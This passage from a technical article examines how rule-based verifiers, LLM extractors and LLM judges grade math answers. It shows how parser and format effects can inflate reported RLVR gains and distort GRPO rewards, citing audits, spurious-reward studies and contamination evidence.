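The tolerances in use differ by many orders of magnitude. HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution* documents an evaluator with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁹ and an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁸. CAMEL-AI's *camel.verifiers.math verifier* documents a wrapper around Math-Verify that rounds to six decimal places by default. STACK's default tolerance is 0.05. The table applies these settings and a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ to three answers, considering only the numerical comparison.

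| Setting | 0.333333 for 1/3 | 0.33 for 1/3 | 10,001 for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative 10⁻⁹, absolute 10⁻⁸ | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Rounding to six decimals | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Relative 10⁻⁴ | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Relative 0.05 | accepts | accepts | accepts |

With a relative tolerance, the allowed error grows with the size of the reference answer. The third setting seems strict for fractions, but it accepts a whole number that is off by one once the reference reaches 10,000. This can't affect AIME problems, whose answers never exceed 999, but other counting problems often have much larger answers. A verifier can avoid the error by requiring an exact match whenever the reference is a whole number.

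### An audit of four verifiers

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured how often widely used verifiers reject correct answers that are written differently from the reference. The method rewrites a benchmark's reference answer in a way that can't change its meaning, such as by adding a full stop or using `\dfrac` instead of `\frac`. The verifier then compares the rewrite with the original. Any rejection must be a false negative, so no person or judge model has to label the answers.

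A second group of rewrites changes the meaning, for example by adding one to a number, so accepting any of them is a false positive. A third group adds a box, a unit or the words "The answer is". Whether a verifier should accept these depends on its stated scope, so Xin reports them separately and doesn't count them as errors.

The audit used 4,990 reference answers and 43 rewrites in 14 categories. 2,990 of the answers came from GSM8K, MATH and the larger Big-Math collection. Xin created the other 2,000, mainly because sets and intervals are only 0.1% of the answers in those collections. Running four verifier configurations on the rewrites produced 307,420 verdicts. The table below shows the results for rewrites that keep the meaning. Its last column is calculated from Xin's counts for each category.

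| Verifier | Accepted, among forms it claims to handle | Returned a verdict | Accepted, among all 31,266 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% | 87% |
| Cascade: exact string, then number within 10⁻⁴, then SymPy | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX (default) | 79.9% | 100% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions only | 53.8% | 100% | 42% |

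The first column leaves out the forms that each verifier doesn't claim to handle, so the range from 53.8% to 95.2% isn't quite a spread on identical inputs, although Xin describes it as one. The string normaliser, for example, isn't penalised for rejecting every set and every unreduced fraction. On the same inputs, the range is 42% to 87%, and the normaliser and the cascade are level.

The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Nearly half of these disagreements involved forms that the plain-expression setting isn't meant to parse. The configurations also disagreed on about 36% of the pairs whose forms both are meant to handle. A report that names only Math-Verify therefore omits a setting that can change many verdicts.

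#### Full stops and line breaks

Both Math-Verify configurations accepted `\frac{1}{2}` alone but rejected it when a full stop or line break followed. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the LaTeX configuration and 74.1% in the plain one. Xin contrasts this with an earlier Hugging Face guide, which found that an evaluator accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers and attributed the rest to LaTeX parsing. Trailing punctuation is easier to handle than difficult notation, because one line of code can delete a full stop.

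Those shares depend partly on the mix of rewrites, because half of the rewrites in the table change whitespace or punctuation. The conclusion still holds for the LaTeX configuration, which rejected 37.2% of these rewrites and only about 3% of the rest. The plain configuration rejected 50.0% of the whitespace and punctuation rewrites, but also 48.8% of those that changed the mathematical delimiters, so punctuation isn't its particular weakness. The LaTeX configuration also rejected 37.5% of the rewritten sets. There were too few sets to affect its total much, but they would matter on an algebra test whose answers include many sets.

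#### Rejecting an answer or returning no verdict

A verifier can return "false" for a correct answer, or it can crash, run out of time or fail to parse the input and return nothing. Xin measures the second problem as coverage:

coverage = (number of "true" verdicts + number of "false" verdicts) / number of inputs

The cascade had 87.3% coverage and was right about every rewrite it judged. All its losses came from inputs it couldn't parse, including every set and unreduced fraction. The string normaliser judged everything but wrongly rejected about as many answers. Xin's counts imply that these were almost exactly the same answers, since the two verifiers disagreed on only 0.4% of the pairs they both judged.

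A benchmark that counts both a missing verdict and a false rejection as 0 gives the two verifiers nearly the same score. But an evaluator can detect a missing verdict and send the answer to another verifier, while a false rejection looks the same as a correct rejection of a wrong answer. The distinction also matters for false positives, because a verifier that crashes on every wrong answer would otherwise appear to reject them all. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier* separates the outcomes by returning an error if either expression fails to parse. According to a comment in the code, the reference must be the first argument, so swapping the arguments can change the verdict.

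#### Off-by-one answers from 10,000 upwards

For the false-positive test, Xin gave the four verifiers whole numbers that were off by one, and three rejected all of them. The cascade, which has a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, rejected all 1,081 answers with a reference below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with a reference of 10,000 or more. Its overall false-positive rate of 16.0% does not show that it fails every time on these answers above the threshold.

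*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) reports a similar weakness in another mathematics checker. The checker still accepted 28 of 120 wrong answers after the researchers required a final-answer marker. Tightening the numerical comparison reduced that number to zero.

#### What the audit can't show

Xin chose the rewrites to cover many forms, not to match how often models produce each one. A model may end its boxed answers with a full stop one time in a hundred, or never. The percentages therefore can't be used to correct a benchmark score. Xin also suggests that they give a lower bound on the false-negative rate for real outputs. That doesn't follow, because the plain configuration failed on 46% of the rewrites it is meant to handle, while an earlier study put the rate for real outputs near 38%. The audit is best used as a list of forms to test before an evaluation.

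Huang and colleagues measured how often rule-based verifiers reject correct answers in real model outputs. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets, collected 8,000 responses from four models, and used GPT-4o to label whether each response matched the reference. When three rule-based verifiers checked the responses of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, the answers they accepted were almost always correct, but the share of correct answers they accepted fell to 78% on the hardest dataset, Skywork-OR1. The Hugging Face verifier also missed more correct answers from reasoning models than from weaker models, so rules can understate the better model's advantage. On general science questions, the Hugging Face verifier accepted only 47% of correct answers.

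Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% of which were correct. The audit looked only at rejections, so it doesn't measure what share of all correct answers were wrongly rejected.

### Language models as extractors

A language model can serve as an extractor or a judge. An extractor reads the completion and returns the answer, which a program then compares with the reference. A judge decides whether the answer matches the reference.

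*LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) uses GPT-4o to extract answers to logic exercises, some of which ask a model to translate a sentence into a formula. Many formulas can express the same sentence, so the theorem prover Z3 checks whether the extracted formula is logically equivalent to the reference. To test the extractor, the researchers had GPT-4o check its extractions from a sample of 100 responses, and a person reviewed the five it flagged and ten of the others. One extraction was clearly wrong, because the model had revised part of its answer midway and GPT-4o returned the old version. Another was ambiguous. The researchers report that 98–99% of extractions were faithful to the response.

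The evidence for that figure is weak. GPT-4o was checking its own work, and people checked only 15 of the 100 cases. They found no errors in ten unflagged cases, but the error rate among the rest could still be as high as about 26% (at 95% confidence).

*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Its benchmark, BOULDER, asks travel questions, such as the price of a group ticket, both in isolation and within a conversation. A travel assistant wouldn't put its answer in a box, so the researchers used Qwen3-30B to extract the price, time or list of places. People checked 5,760 extractions and found 95–99% of them correct, depending on the task. Agreement was high on the 160 cases that two people labelled, with a kappa of 0.94.

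The extractor's accuracy also varied with the model under test, from 93.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 98.6% for Command A. A 5-point difference can affect a close comparison, and the researchers correct for it statistically. They consider an extractor much more reliable than a judge, but they didn't test a judge on the same outputs. Their argument is still plausible, because an extractor for a price or a time only has to read the response, and anyone can check its output against the text.

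### Language models as judges

Jo and colleagues tried several models as judges on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and checked some of them against human labels on 100 outputs each. Qwen3-32B rejected 43 of the 51 correct answers in its sample, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B accepted 64 of the 70 wrong answers in its sample. xVerify, a model trained to compare answers, rejected all 23 correct answers. Simple string matching on regenerated answers missed 10 of 75 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

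At least two of these results look more like the product of faulty set-ups than of bias in the judges, which is how Jo and colleagues explain them. Qwen3-32B marked 3.1% of its own outputs correct, while the 14- and 8-billion-parameter versions marked about 49% of the same outputs correct. xVerify gave four of the five models an accuracy of 0.0%, but Huang and colleagues found a smaller version of it to be among the better judges of mathematics answers. A program also has to parse the judge's verdict, so a parsing error there could make a capable judge seem to reject everything. Running each judge on a few obviously correct and obviously wrong answers would reveal either fault.

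Other judges agree closely with people. In the study by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o's labels had a kappa of 0.93 with human labels on 1,000 examples. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o-mini agreed almost perfectly with people on final answers.

It is hard to predict whether a judge will err more by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite one judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. They also cite a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Majority voting among judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study that the survey covers, the votes of nine frontier judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

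### Rules first, then a judge

Many evaluators now combine rule-based checks with a model judge. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) first checks answers with SymPy and uses Anthropic's Opus 5 only if that check fails or is inconclusive. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) sends a judge only the answers its checker marked incorrect.

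Huang and colleagues found that this arrangement accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than rules alone, and more than 98% of the answers it accepted were correct. It could also outperform a small judge alone, because small models sometimes overthink easy cases. The best judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for the task, recovered 86% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model without this training recovered 51%.

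As in a cascade of extraction rules, the second stage runs only when the first fails, so the judge can't reject an off-by-one answer that the rules accepted. It can only raise a score, and its false positives raise the scores of weak models most. Suppose the rules reject 10% of correct answers and accept no wrong ones. The judge recovers 86% of the rejected correct answers but also accepts 5% of the wrong ones.

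| True accuracy | Rules only | Rules, then judge |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72.0% | 79.9% |
| 20% | 18.0% | 23.7% |

The judge corrects the strong model's score almost exactly, partly because the judge's errors cancel out, but it overstates the weak model's score. Reporting the score with and without the judge shows how much the judge changes it.

### When each choice is preferable

For whole numbers and option letters, rules are usually the best choice. They take little compute, give the same result every time and let a reader see why an answer failed. Most of their known faults on such answers have simple fixes, such as deleting trailing punctuation and requiring whole numbers to match exactly.

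The combined method is worth using for expressions, sets and intervals, with a strong judge checking whatever the rules reject or can't parse. If the same kind of rejection recurs, adding a rule is better than calling the judge each time. *AutoVerifier* (2026) does this systematically. It records recurring errors, adds code to handle them once that code passes a test on earlier cases, and leaves only the unresolved answers to a model.

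An extractor is preferable when the answer has a simple type but the model states it in free prose, as in BOULDER. It also suits tasks like those in LogicSkills, where a program can check the answer's meaning once the answer is in a form it can parse.

General science questions, and others whose answers depend on units or wording, are hard to grade without a judge model, because rules may reject half of the correct answers. The judge's input should include the question as well as the two answers, because without the question 3245/5 could be either the answer or the calculation to be done. Small generative judges need particular care if their verdicts will serve as training rewards, because Huang and colleagues got some of them to accept a single bracket as a correct answer.

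## Checking whether a reported gain is only better formatting

Developers often test a model before and after training and report the difference as a gain in ability. But part of the difference may come only from the model learning to put its answers where the parser can extract them.

Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, both among those the parser can read and among those it can't. Before training, the parse rate is 75%, so the score is 0.75 × 80% = 60.0%. Training raises the parse rate to 98%, and the score becomes 0.98 × 80% = 78.4%. The developer reports a gain of 18.4 points, although the model is no better at solving problems.

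Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, write the score as a product:

accuracy = q × u

Here q is the parse rate and u is the share of readable answers that are right. With q̄ and ū as the averages of the values before and after training, any gain splits into two parts:

change in accuracy = ū × (change in q) + q̄ × (change in u)

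If u had also risen, from 80% to 84%, the score would have risen from 60% to about 82%. About 19 of those 22 points would have come from the higher parse rate and 3 from better answers.

This split can mislead, because the answers that become readable may be less accurate than those that were already readable. If only 40% of the unreadable answers were right, and training made nearly all of them readable without changing any answer, u would fall from 80% to about 71% and the model would seem to have got worse. To avoid this mistake, an evaluator needs a second way to read the completions that the first parser couldn't.

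### Reading the same outputs twice

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared models before and after RLVR training on mathematics. Lyu scored each model's saved outputs with extractors copied from public code, then with a new extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer in a box or in the text. The format gain is the part of the reported gain that disappears with the new extractor.

On 500 school science questions from ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B's measured gain from training was 30.6 points with an extractor that read only boxed answers and 9.8 points with the new extractor on the same outputs. In one example, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model put the B in a box, so the first extractor credited only the trained model. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, the average gain fell from 22.5 points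 to 4.0 with the new extractor, so 82% of the original gain came from formatting. The figure was 77% when language models, rather than the new extractor, read a sample of the responses.

The 82% is not an estimate for published results, because Lyu wrote the prompts and applied box-first extractors to benchmarks for which the extractors' own repositories don't use them. With an extractor from Qwen's mathematics code, which also reads answer letters in the text, the gain on the ARC-Challenge outputs was only 1.0 point. This extractor found base-model answers that Lyu's had missed, so even the 9.8 is too high.

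The share of the gain that comes from formatting also depends on the model and the benchmark. It was about 2% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with a different recipe, though the 95% interval runs from −18.5% to 19.9%. That base model already boxed nearly every answer when prompted to. On GSM8K and MATH-500, both base and trained models boxed 96–97% of the answers that Lyu's extractor could parse, and extractors that accept only boxed answers showed almost no gain from formatting.

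Chang and colleagues found a large gain from formatting on GSM8K, where their prompt asked for the answer after the marker `####`. Training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score from 11.1% to 75.4% under a strict parser that required the marker, but by only 4.6 points under a parser that took the last number when the marker was missing. A single worked example in the prompt closed much of this gap without training, raising the untrained model's strict score to 55.5%. With the example included, training added only 16.8 points.

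Two annotators also labelled 625 responses from three experiments. In all three, the strict score rose by more than the share of correct answers did. For this model, the true gain estimated from the labels could be between −27 and +30 points, a range too wide to tell whether it improved. Math-Verify measured a gain of 3.9 points, with an interval of 1.4 to 6.4, so a small improvement is likely.

A gain measured early in training may be mostly better formatting, while a later one may include a real improvement. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained the same small model to wrap its answers in a tag. A short run raised the share of tagged outputs from 9.2% to 53.3% and strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5%, while accuracy regardless of format changed much less. Another 2,000 steps raised the tagged share to 98.3% and accuracy regardless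 of format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

### The dispute over starting scores

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu brought the problem to wide attention in a 2025 essay, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*. They examined seven popular papers, some of which reported gains from a single training example or from rewarding a model's own confidence. Most of the papers gave the starting model a lower score than it had in Qwen's official figures or a standardised evaluation. In quite a few, even the trained model scored below the starting model's better published figure.

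The essay lists answer formats, parsing, sampling temperature and token limits as suspected causes. It also argues that training should at least beat a few-shot prompt, which contains a few worked examples and requires no training. Because the essay compares published numbers and infers the causes from each paper's description of its settings, it can't show how many points came from parsing.

The most disputed figure is Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven papers, uses a baseline of 49.4%. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured 64.3% in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, and papers on two other training projects, Absolute Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, report 64.8% and 63.6%. A commenter on the essay found 49% believable because Qwen's own paper gives only 55.4%. The essay's authors replied that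 Qwen's figure isn't comparable because it is for the full MATH benchmark.

The commenter also raised a more serious objection, that a better harness might add 15 points to the scores both before and after training, leaving the gain unchanged. The essay's authors agreed that someone should ideally score all the models with one reliable set-up, but as far as they knew, the trained checkpoints had not been released. The commenter concluded that the papers gave too little evidence for their claims. The essay's evidence supports that conclusion, but not the stronger one that the claims were false.

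### What one standard harness found

Hochlehnert and colleagues did score several released models with one harness. They repeated each test with different random seeds and tuned the sampling settings for each model. These are the MATH-500 results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three models trained from it by reinforcement learning:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 64.3% |
| LIMR | 76.5% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9% |
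| Oat-Zero | 79.4% |

Training still adds 12 to 15 points when measured from the higher starting score. This partly supports the commenter, although none of these models comes from the experiments with random or incorrect rewards. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%, higher than all of them.

Many other gains disappeared. The Open-RS models start from a small model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's output, and their developers reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. Of the models trained from the same starting model, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across benchmarks.

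Instruction-tuned models did best with a mathematics prompt inside their own chat template and lost accuracy without the template. Base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better with no template, so using the same prompt for both checkpoints in a comparison can put one at a disadvantage. Lower token limits also reduced accuracy, including for Phi-4-reasoning.

There is less evidence on parsing. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran two models through two evaluation programs, lighteval and evalchemy, with the same sampling settings, seeds and hardware. On AIME 2024, one model scored 26.6% with both programs, but the other scored 22.2% with lighteval and 17.7% with evalchemy. The researchers describe such differences as generally 1 to 2 points, but this one is 4.5. The programs can differ in prompt templates and in how they run the model, not only in answer extraction, and scores from three runs on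 30 questions can vary a lot by chance.

They advise using an extractor that handles parsing problems and recognises equivalent expressions, so that formatting doesn't produce false gains. This is more important than using the same extractor for both checkpoints. Lyu applied each extractor to both models, and most of the gain still came from formatting.

### Gains from rewards that ignore the right answer

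Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards that don't depend on the right answer. The format reward went to any completion with a non-empty box. The random reward went to half of the completions, chosen at random. The incorrect reward went only to completions whose answers matched a wrong label. The table shows the gains on MATH-500. Its last column, calculated from the published figures, compares each final score with the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for the untrained model.

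| Reward | Reported gain | Final score | Final score minus 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 78.5% | +14.2 |
| Incorrect labels | 24.1 | 73.5% | +9.2 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.8% | +6.5 |
| Format only | 13.8 | 63.2% | −1.1 |

The abstract of the February 2026 revision repeats the gains for correct and random rewards. The other two gains come from the first version, of June 2025. If the original set-up underestimated only the untrained model's accuracy, the last column is the better estimate, and training with the format reward raised measured accuracy no more than a better evaluation would have. If it underestimated the trained models' accuracy too, the true gains lie between the two columns.

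#### Format learning

The format reward's result is what one would expect if the model had only learned to box its answers. Nathan Lambert, one of the paper's co-authors, wrote in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that much small-scale, open-source work on RLVR is "to some extent about formatting". Two of the papers that Chandak and colleagues criticised also tested this explanation. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), accuracy rose as the model boxed more answers, but on MATH-500 it kept rising after the share of boxed answers was already high. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that its confidence reward generally outperformed a format reward.

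Unboxed answers are unlikely to explain the whole gain on MATH-500. Lyu found that base models boxed nearly all their readable answers there, and Shao and colleagues used Qwen's default system prompt, which includes an instruction to box the answer.

The researchers think training made the model use a method it already knew. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. It was right in 60.9% of the solutions with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with the uninformative rewards raised the share with code to about 90% or more. Starting each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the untrained model's score from 49.4% to 64.4%, so wording alone can change the starting score by 15 points.

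In another test, Shao and colleagues gave the format reward only to boxed solutions without Python, and the gain disappeared. Better formatting could still explain the original gain, even though this test also rewarded boxes. The new condition discouraged Python, the model's more accurate method, and the lost accuracy may have cancelled a gain from better formatting.

Random rewards can strengthen an existing habit because GRPO clips, or limits, how far an update can shift the probability of a piece of text, and this limit favours text that was already likely. Without clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a toy problem with two equally good options, where GRPO drifted towards whichever one the model was more likely to choose at the start. The clipping result doesn't show whether the habit that raised the score was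 writing code, boxing answers or recalling memorised solutions.

#### Contaminated benchmarks

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions were in the model's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. From this partial text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%. This is strong evidence that much of MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data.

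They then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved it steadily, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards, given for wrong answers, quickly made it worse. They concluded that the surprising gains on MATH-500 came from the model recalling answers.

The official chat template sharply lowered the base model's accuracy on MATH-500, and much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy the model had without the template.

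*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also studies memorisation and treats questions that change from wrong to right during training as leaked. That rule needs a parsing check first, because a question would also count as leaked if the model's answer was already correct and training only made it readable to the parser.

#### Prior strength on the task

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that unusual rewards work when the model is already good at the task. They measure how good it is with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Across several model families and kinds of task, many of the surprising results appeared only where pass@k was high before training. Standard training with correct rewards also worked on harder tasks.

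Results on the new arithmetic problems can't separate this explanation from contamination. The model had not seen these problems, but many were probably also hard for it, since one sample answer is 8586.00036544592. The AIME results are ambiguous for the same reason. Format, random and incorrect rewards each added about 10 points on the 2024 problems, but between −0.4 and 4.5 on the 2025 problems, which were written after the models' training data ended. The 2025 set was also harder for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 8.7% on it and 20.7% on the 2024 set under the standard harness.

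The explanations do predict different results in these tests:

| Explanation | Same outputs, parser that accepts more formats | New problems with high pass@k | New problems with low pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format learning | gain shrinks or disappears | gain under the strict parser only | little gain, as few answers are right |
| Contamination | gain remains | no gain | no gain |
| Prior strength | gain remains | gain | little or no gain |

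The first test needs only saved outputs. The second distinguishes contamination from prior strength if the problems are truly new. More than one explanation can apply to the same model, and all three probably contribute for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500.

### A procedure for checking a gain

Wang and Heckel (2026) suggest making models equally familiar with a benchmark before comparing them, in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. They train every model on one labelled example and then on the benchmark's questions, rewarding answers that match the model's own majority answer. After this training, the average published gap of 27 points between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its fine-tuned versions almost vanished, although a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output kept its lead.

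They attribute most of the original gap to familiarity with the task, but their method gives the base model a form of reinforcement learning too. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, a similar majority-vote reward alone raised this model's score by 27.1 points. The result therefore can't show how much of the gap was formatting. The following checks leave the weights unchanged:

1. **Save every completion from both checkpoints.** Use the same token limit for both, record the finish reasons, and test each checkpoint with and without its chat template if the template might matter.
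2. **Score the saved text with several parsers.** Include the original parser and one that also reads answers stated outside the requested format. On Lyu's ARC-Challenge outputs, four public extractors reported changes from −1.8 to +30.6 points, so one parser can't show how much the result depends on parsing.
3. **Report the parse rate and the accuracy among readable answers separately.** Give both figures for each checkpoint, and read a sample of the unreadable completions to see whether they contain correct answers.
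4. **Add a few-shot baseline.** Show both checkpoints the same worked examples, ending in the requested format. If the gap nearly closes, a prompt could have supplied most of the reported gain.
5. **Release the outputs, and the checkpoints if possible.** Other researchers can then apply a different parser without repeating the training. Lyu did all the scoring on a laptop.

The second parser should recognise the format used in training as well as the one requested in the test. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to box its answers, then asked it to use the `####` marker instead. Before training, the model had used that marker in 95% of responses. In four of five training runs, that share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points, mostly because the model kept boxing its answers. With a parser that accepted only the marker, this would have looked like a large loss of ability.

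A report on the example at the start of this section could look like this. The few-shot figures are also invented, on the assumption that the worked examples change only the format.

| Measurement | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the original parser | 60.0% | 78.4% |
| Parse rate | 75% | 98% |
| Accuracy among readable answers | 80% | 80% |
| Score with a parser that reads every answer | 80.0% | 80.0% |
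| Score with the original parser and a few-shot prompt | 76.0% | 78.4% |

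## Using the parser as a reward in training

If a faulty parser distorts a benchmark score, an evaluator can rescore the saved outputs with a better parser. If the same parser assigned rewards during training, rescoring cannot undo its mistakes, because they have already changed the model. How much each mistake affects the model depends on how the training method turns rewards into updates.

### From rewards to updates in GRPO

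GRPO samples a group of G completions for each question and gives each one a reward r. It then calculates an advantage for each completion, which shows how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation. Training makes completions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An advantage of zero has no effect. *DeepSeek-R1* used 32 questions per training step, with a group of 16 completions for each question.

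Suppose a group has eight completions, four of them correct. With perfect parsing, each correct completion gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the normalized reward is (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 for a correct completion and −1 for a wrong one.

If a strict parser finds no answer in two of the correct completions because their reasoning tags are unclosed, only two completions receive a reward of 1, so the mean reward falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.433.

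| Correct completions the parser misses | Advantage if correct and rewarded | Advantage if correct but missed | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | – | −1.00 |
| Two of four | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| All four | – | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the two correct completions that the parser missed get the same advantage as the four wrong ones. The update still favours correct answers, whose average advantage is +0.58, but the gap between correct and wrong completions falls from 2 to about 1.15. The rest of the update trains the model to close its tag.

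In the last row, all the rewards are equal, so the group gives no gradient and doesn't change the model. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, leaves such groups out and samples more questions until the batch is full. This saves computation, but the training code can't distinguish a question the model can't solve from one whose answers the parser can't read, so it discards both.

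A parsing error has the largest effect when all the other completions in the group get the same reward. If all eight completions are correct, perfect parsing gives no update. If the parser misses one of them, that completion gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38, so the model learns only about formatting from this question. If all eight are wrong but a parser that takes the last number as the answer accepts one by chance, that completion gets +2.65.

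These values are large because the formula divides by a small standard deviation. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) compared versions of the formula and found that removing this division made training more stable on easy questions, where most rewards are the same, but made little difference on hard questions. Without the division, the missed completion in the easy group would get −0.875 and the others +0.125. The update would be smaller but would still concern only formatting.

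### Ways of rewarding the format

The simplest reward design scores only accuracy, so format affects the reward only if the parser needs it to find the answer. A harsher design subtracts points for not following the required format, even if the answer is correct. A third adds a separate format reward, which the model earns whether or not its answer is correct.

The third design follows *DeepSeek-R1*, which in early 2025 gave format and accuracy equal weight in the reward. Its prompt also included an instruction to put the answer inside tags.

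The table shows these designs applied to another group of eight completions. Two are correct and follow the format, two are correct but don't follow it, and four are wrong but follow it. The parser can read every answer except in the second row.

| Reward | Correct, format followed | Correct, format missed | Wrong, format followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, lenient parser | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
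| Accuracy only, parser needs the format | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Accuracy, but −1 for any missing format | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Accuracy plus format, equal weights | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Accuracy × 0.7 plus format × 0.3 | +1.44 | +0.42 | −0.93 |

When correctness and format have equal weights, a wrong answer in the right format earns as much as a correct answer in the wrong format. The advantages are therefore the same as with a strict parser, even though this parser can read every answer. Giving format less weight makes the advantage positive for all correct completions. The penalty in the third row is the most harmful because it discourages correct solutions that lack the format but not wrong solutions that have it.

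Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, tested a penalty of this kind on base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They compared a reward based only on correctness with one that gave −1 to any response without the required format, such as a boxed answer. With the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but its accuracy and the length of its reasoning fell later in training. With the correctness reward alone, Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K rose from 39.7% to 79.2%.

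Zeng and colleagues conclude that strict format rules penalize many correct attempts by models that don't yet follow instructions well. The third row shows how this could happen to Llama. This explains Qwen's later decline less well, because that model already followed the format. The experiment tested a penalty, so it provides little evidence about the effects of a small bonus for good formatting.

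Some evidence suggests that a format bonus is often unnecessary. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) omits the format reward because performance did not differ significantly with or without it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, cites a finding that models can learn the format quickly from an accuracy reward and a well-designed prompt. This may be because, when the parser needs the format, correct completions that follow it get a much higher advantage than correct ones that don't (second row of the table).

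Using the parser as a reward works only if some completions already follow the format. If none do, every reward is zero and the model has nothing to learn from. A format reward or a few worked examples in the prompt can then provide a first signal.

### When the required format differs from the model's habit

Many models tend to give answers in a particular format before training starts. DAPO's prompt specifies a last line that begins with "Answer:", but Qwen's models usually put the answer in a box. Qwen Pilot, a group at Alibaba, reproduced DAPO's training on Qwen2.5-32B and reported in March 2026 that this mismatch causes "significant syntactic friction". The group found that reasoning was noticeably more stable when the prompt matched the model's usual format.

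*Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation* reports that, with DAPO's instruction and search pattern, Qwen3 models scored between 20 and more than 40 points below their published MATH-500 results, probably because they kept boxing their answers, which the pattern didn't recognise. If the same pattern determined the rewards, many groups at the start of training would look like the second or third row of the first table. The model would spend its early updates learning to write "Answer:", and the training curve would show this as rising accuracy.

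A developer can avoid most of this by asking for the model's usual format or by accepting both. But if other software needs one particular layout, a reward that accepts both won't train the model to favor it.

Another option is to change the questions so that their answers are easier to parse. *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer was a whole number. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, for example, the new question asked for a + b + c. The resulting set has about 17,000 problems. Using whole-number answers removes most of the difficulty of comparing expressions, but the parser still has to find the number in the model's output.

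### A small test of format and accuracy rewards

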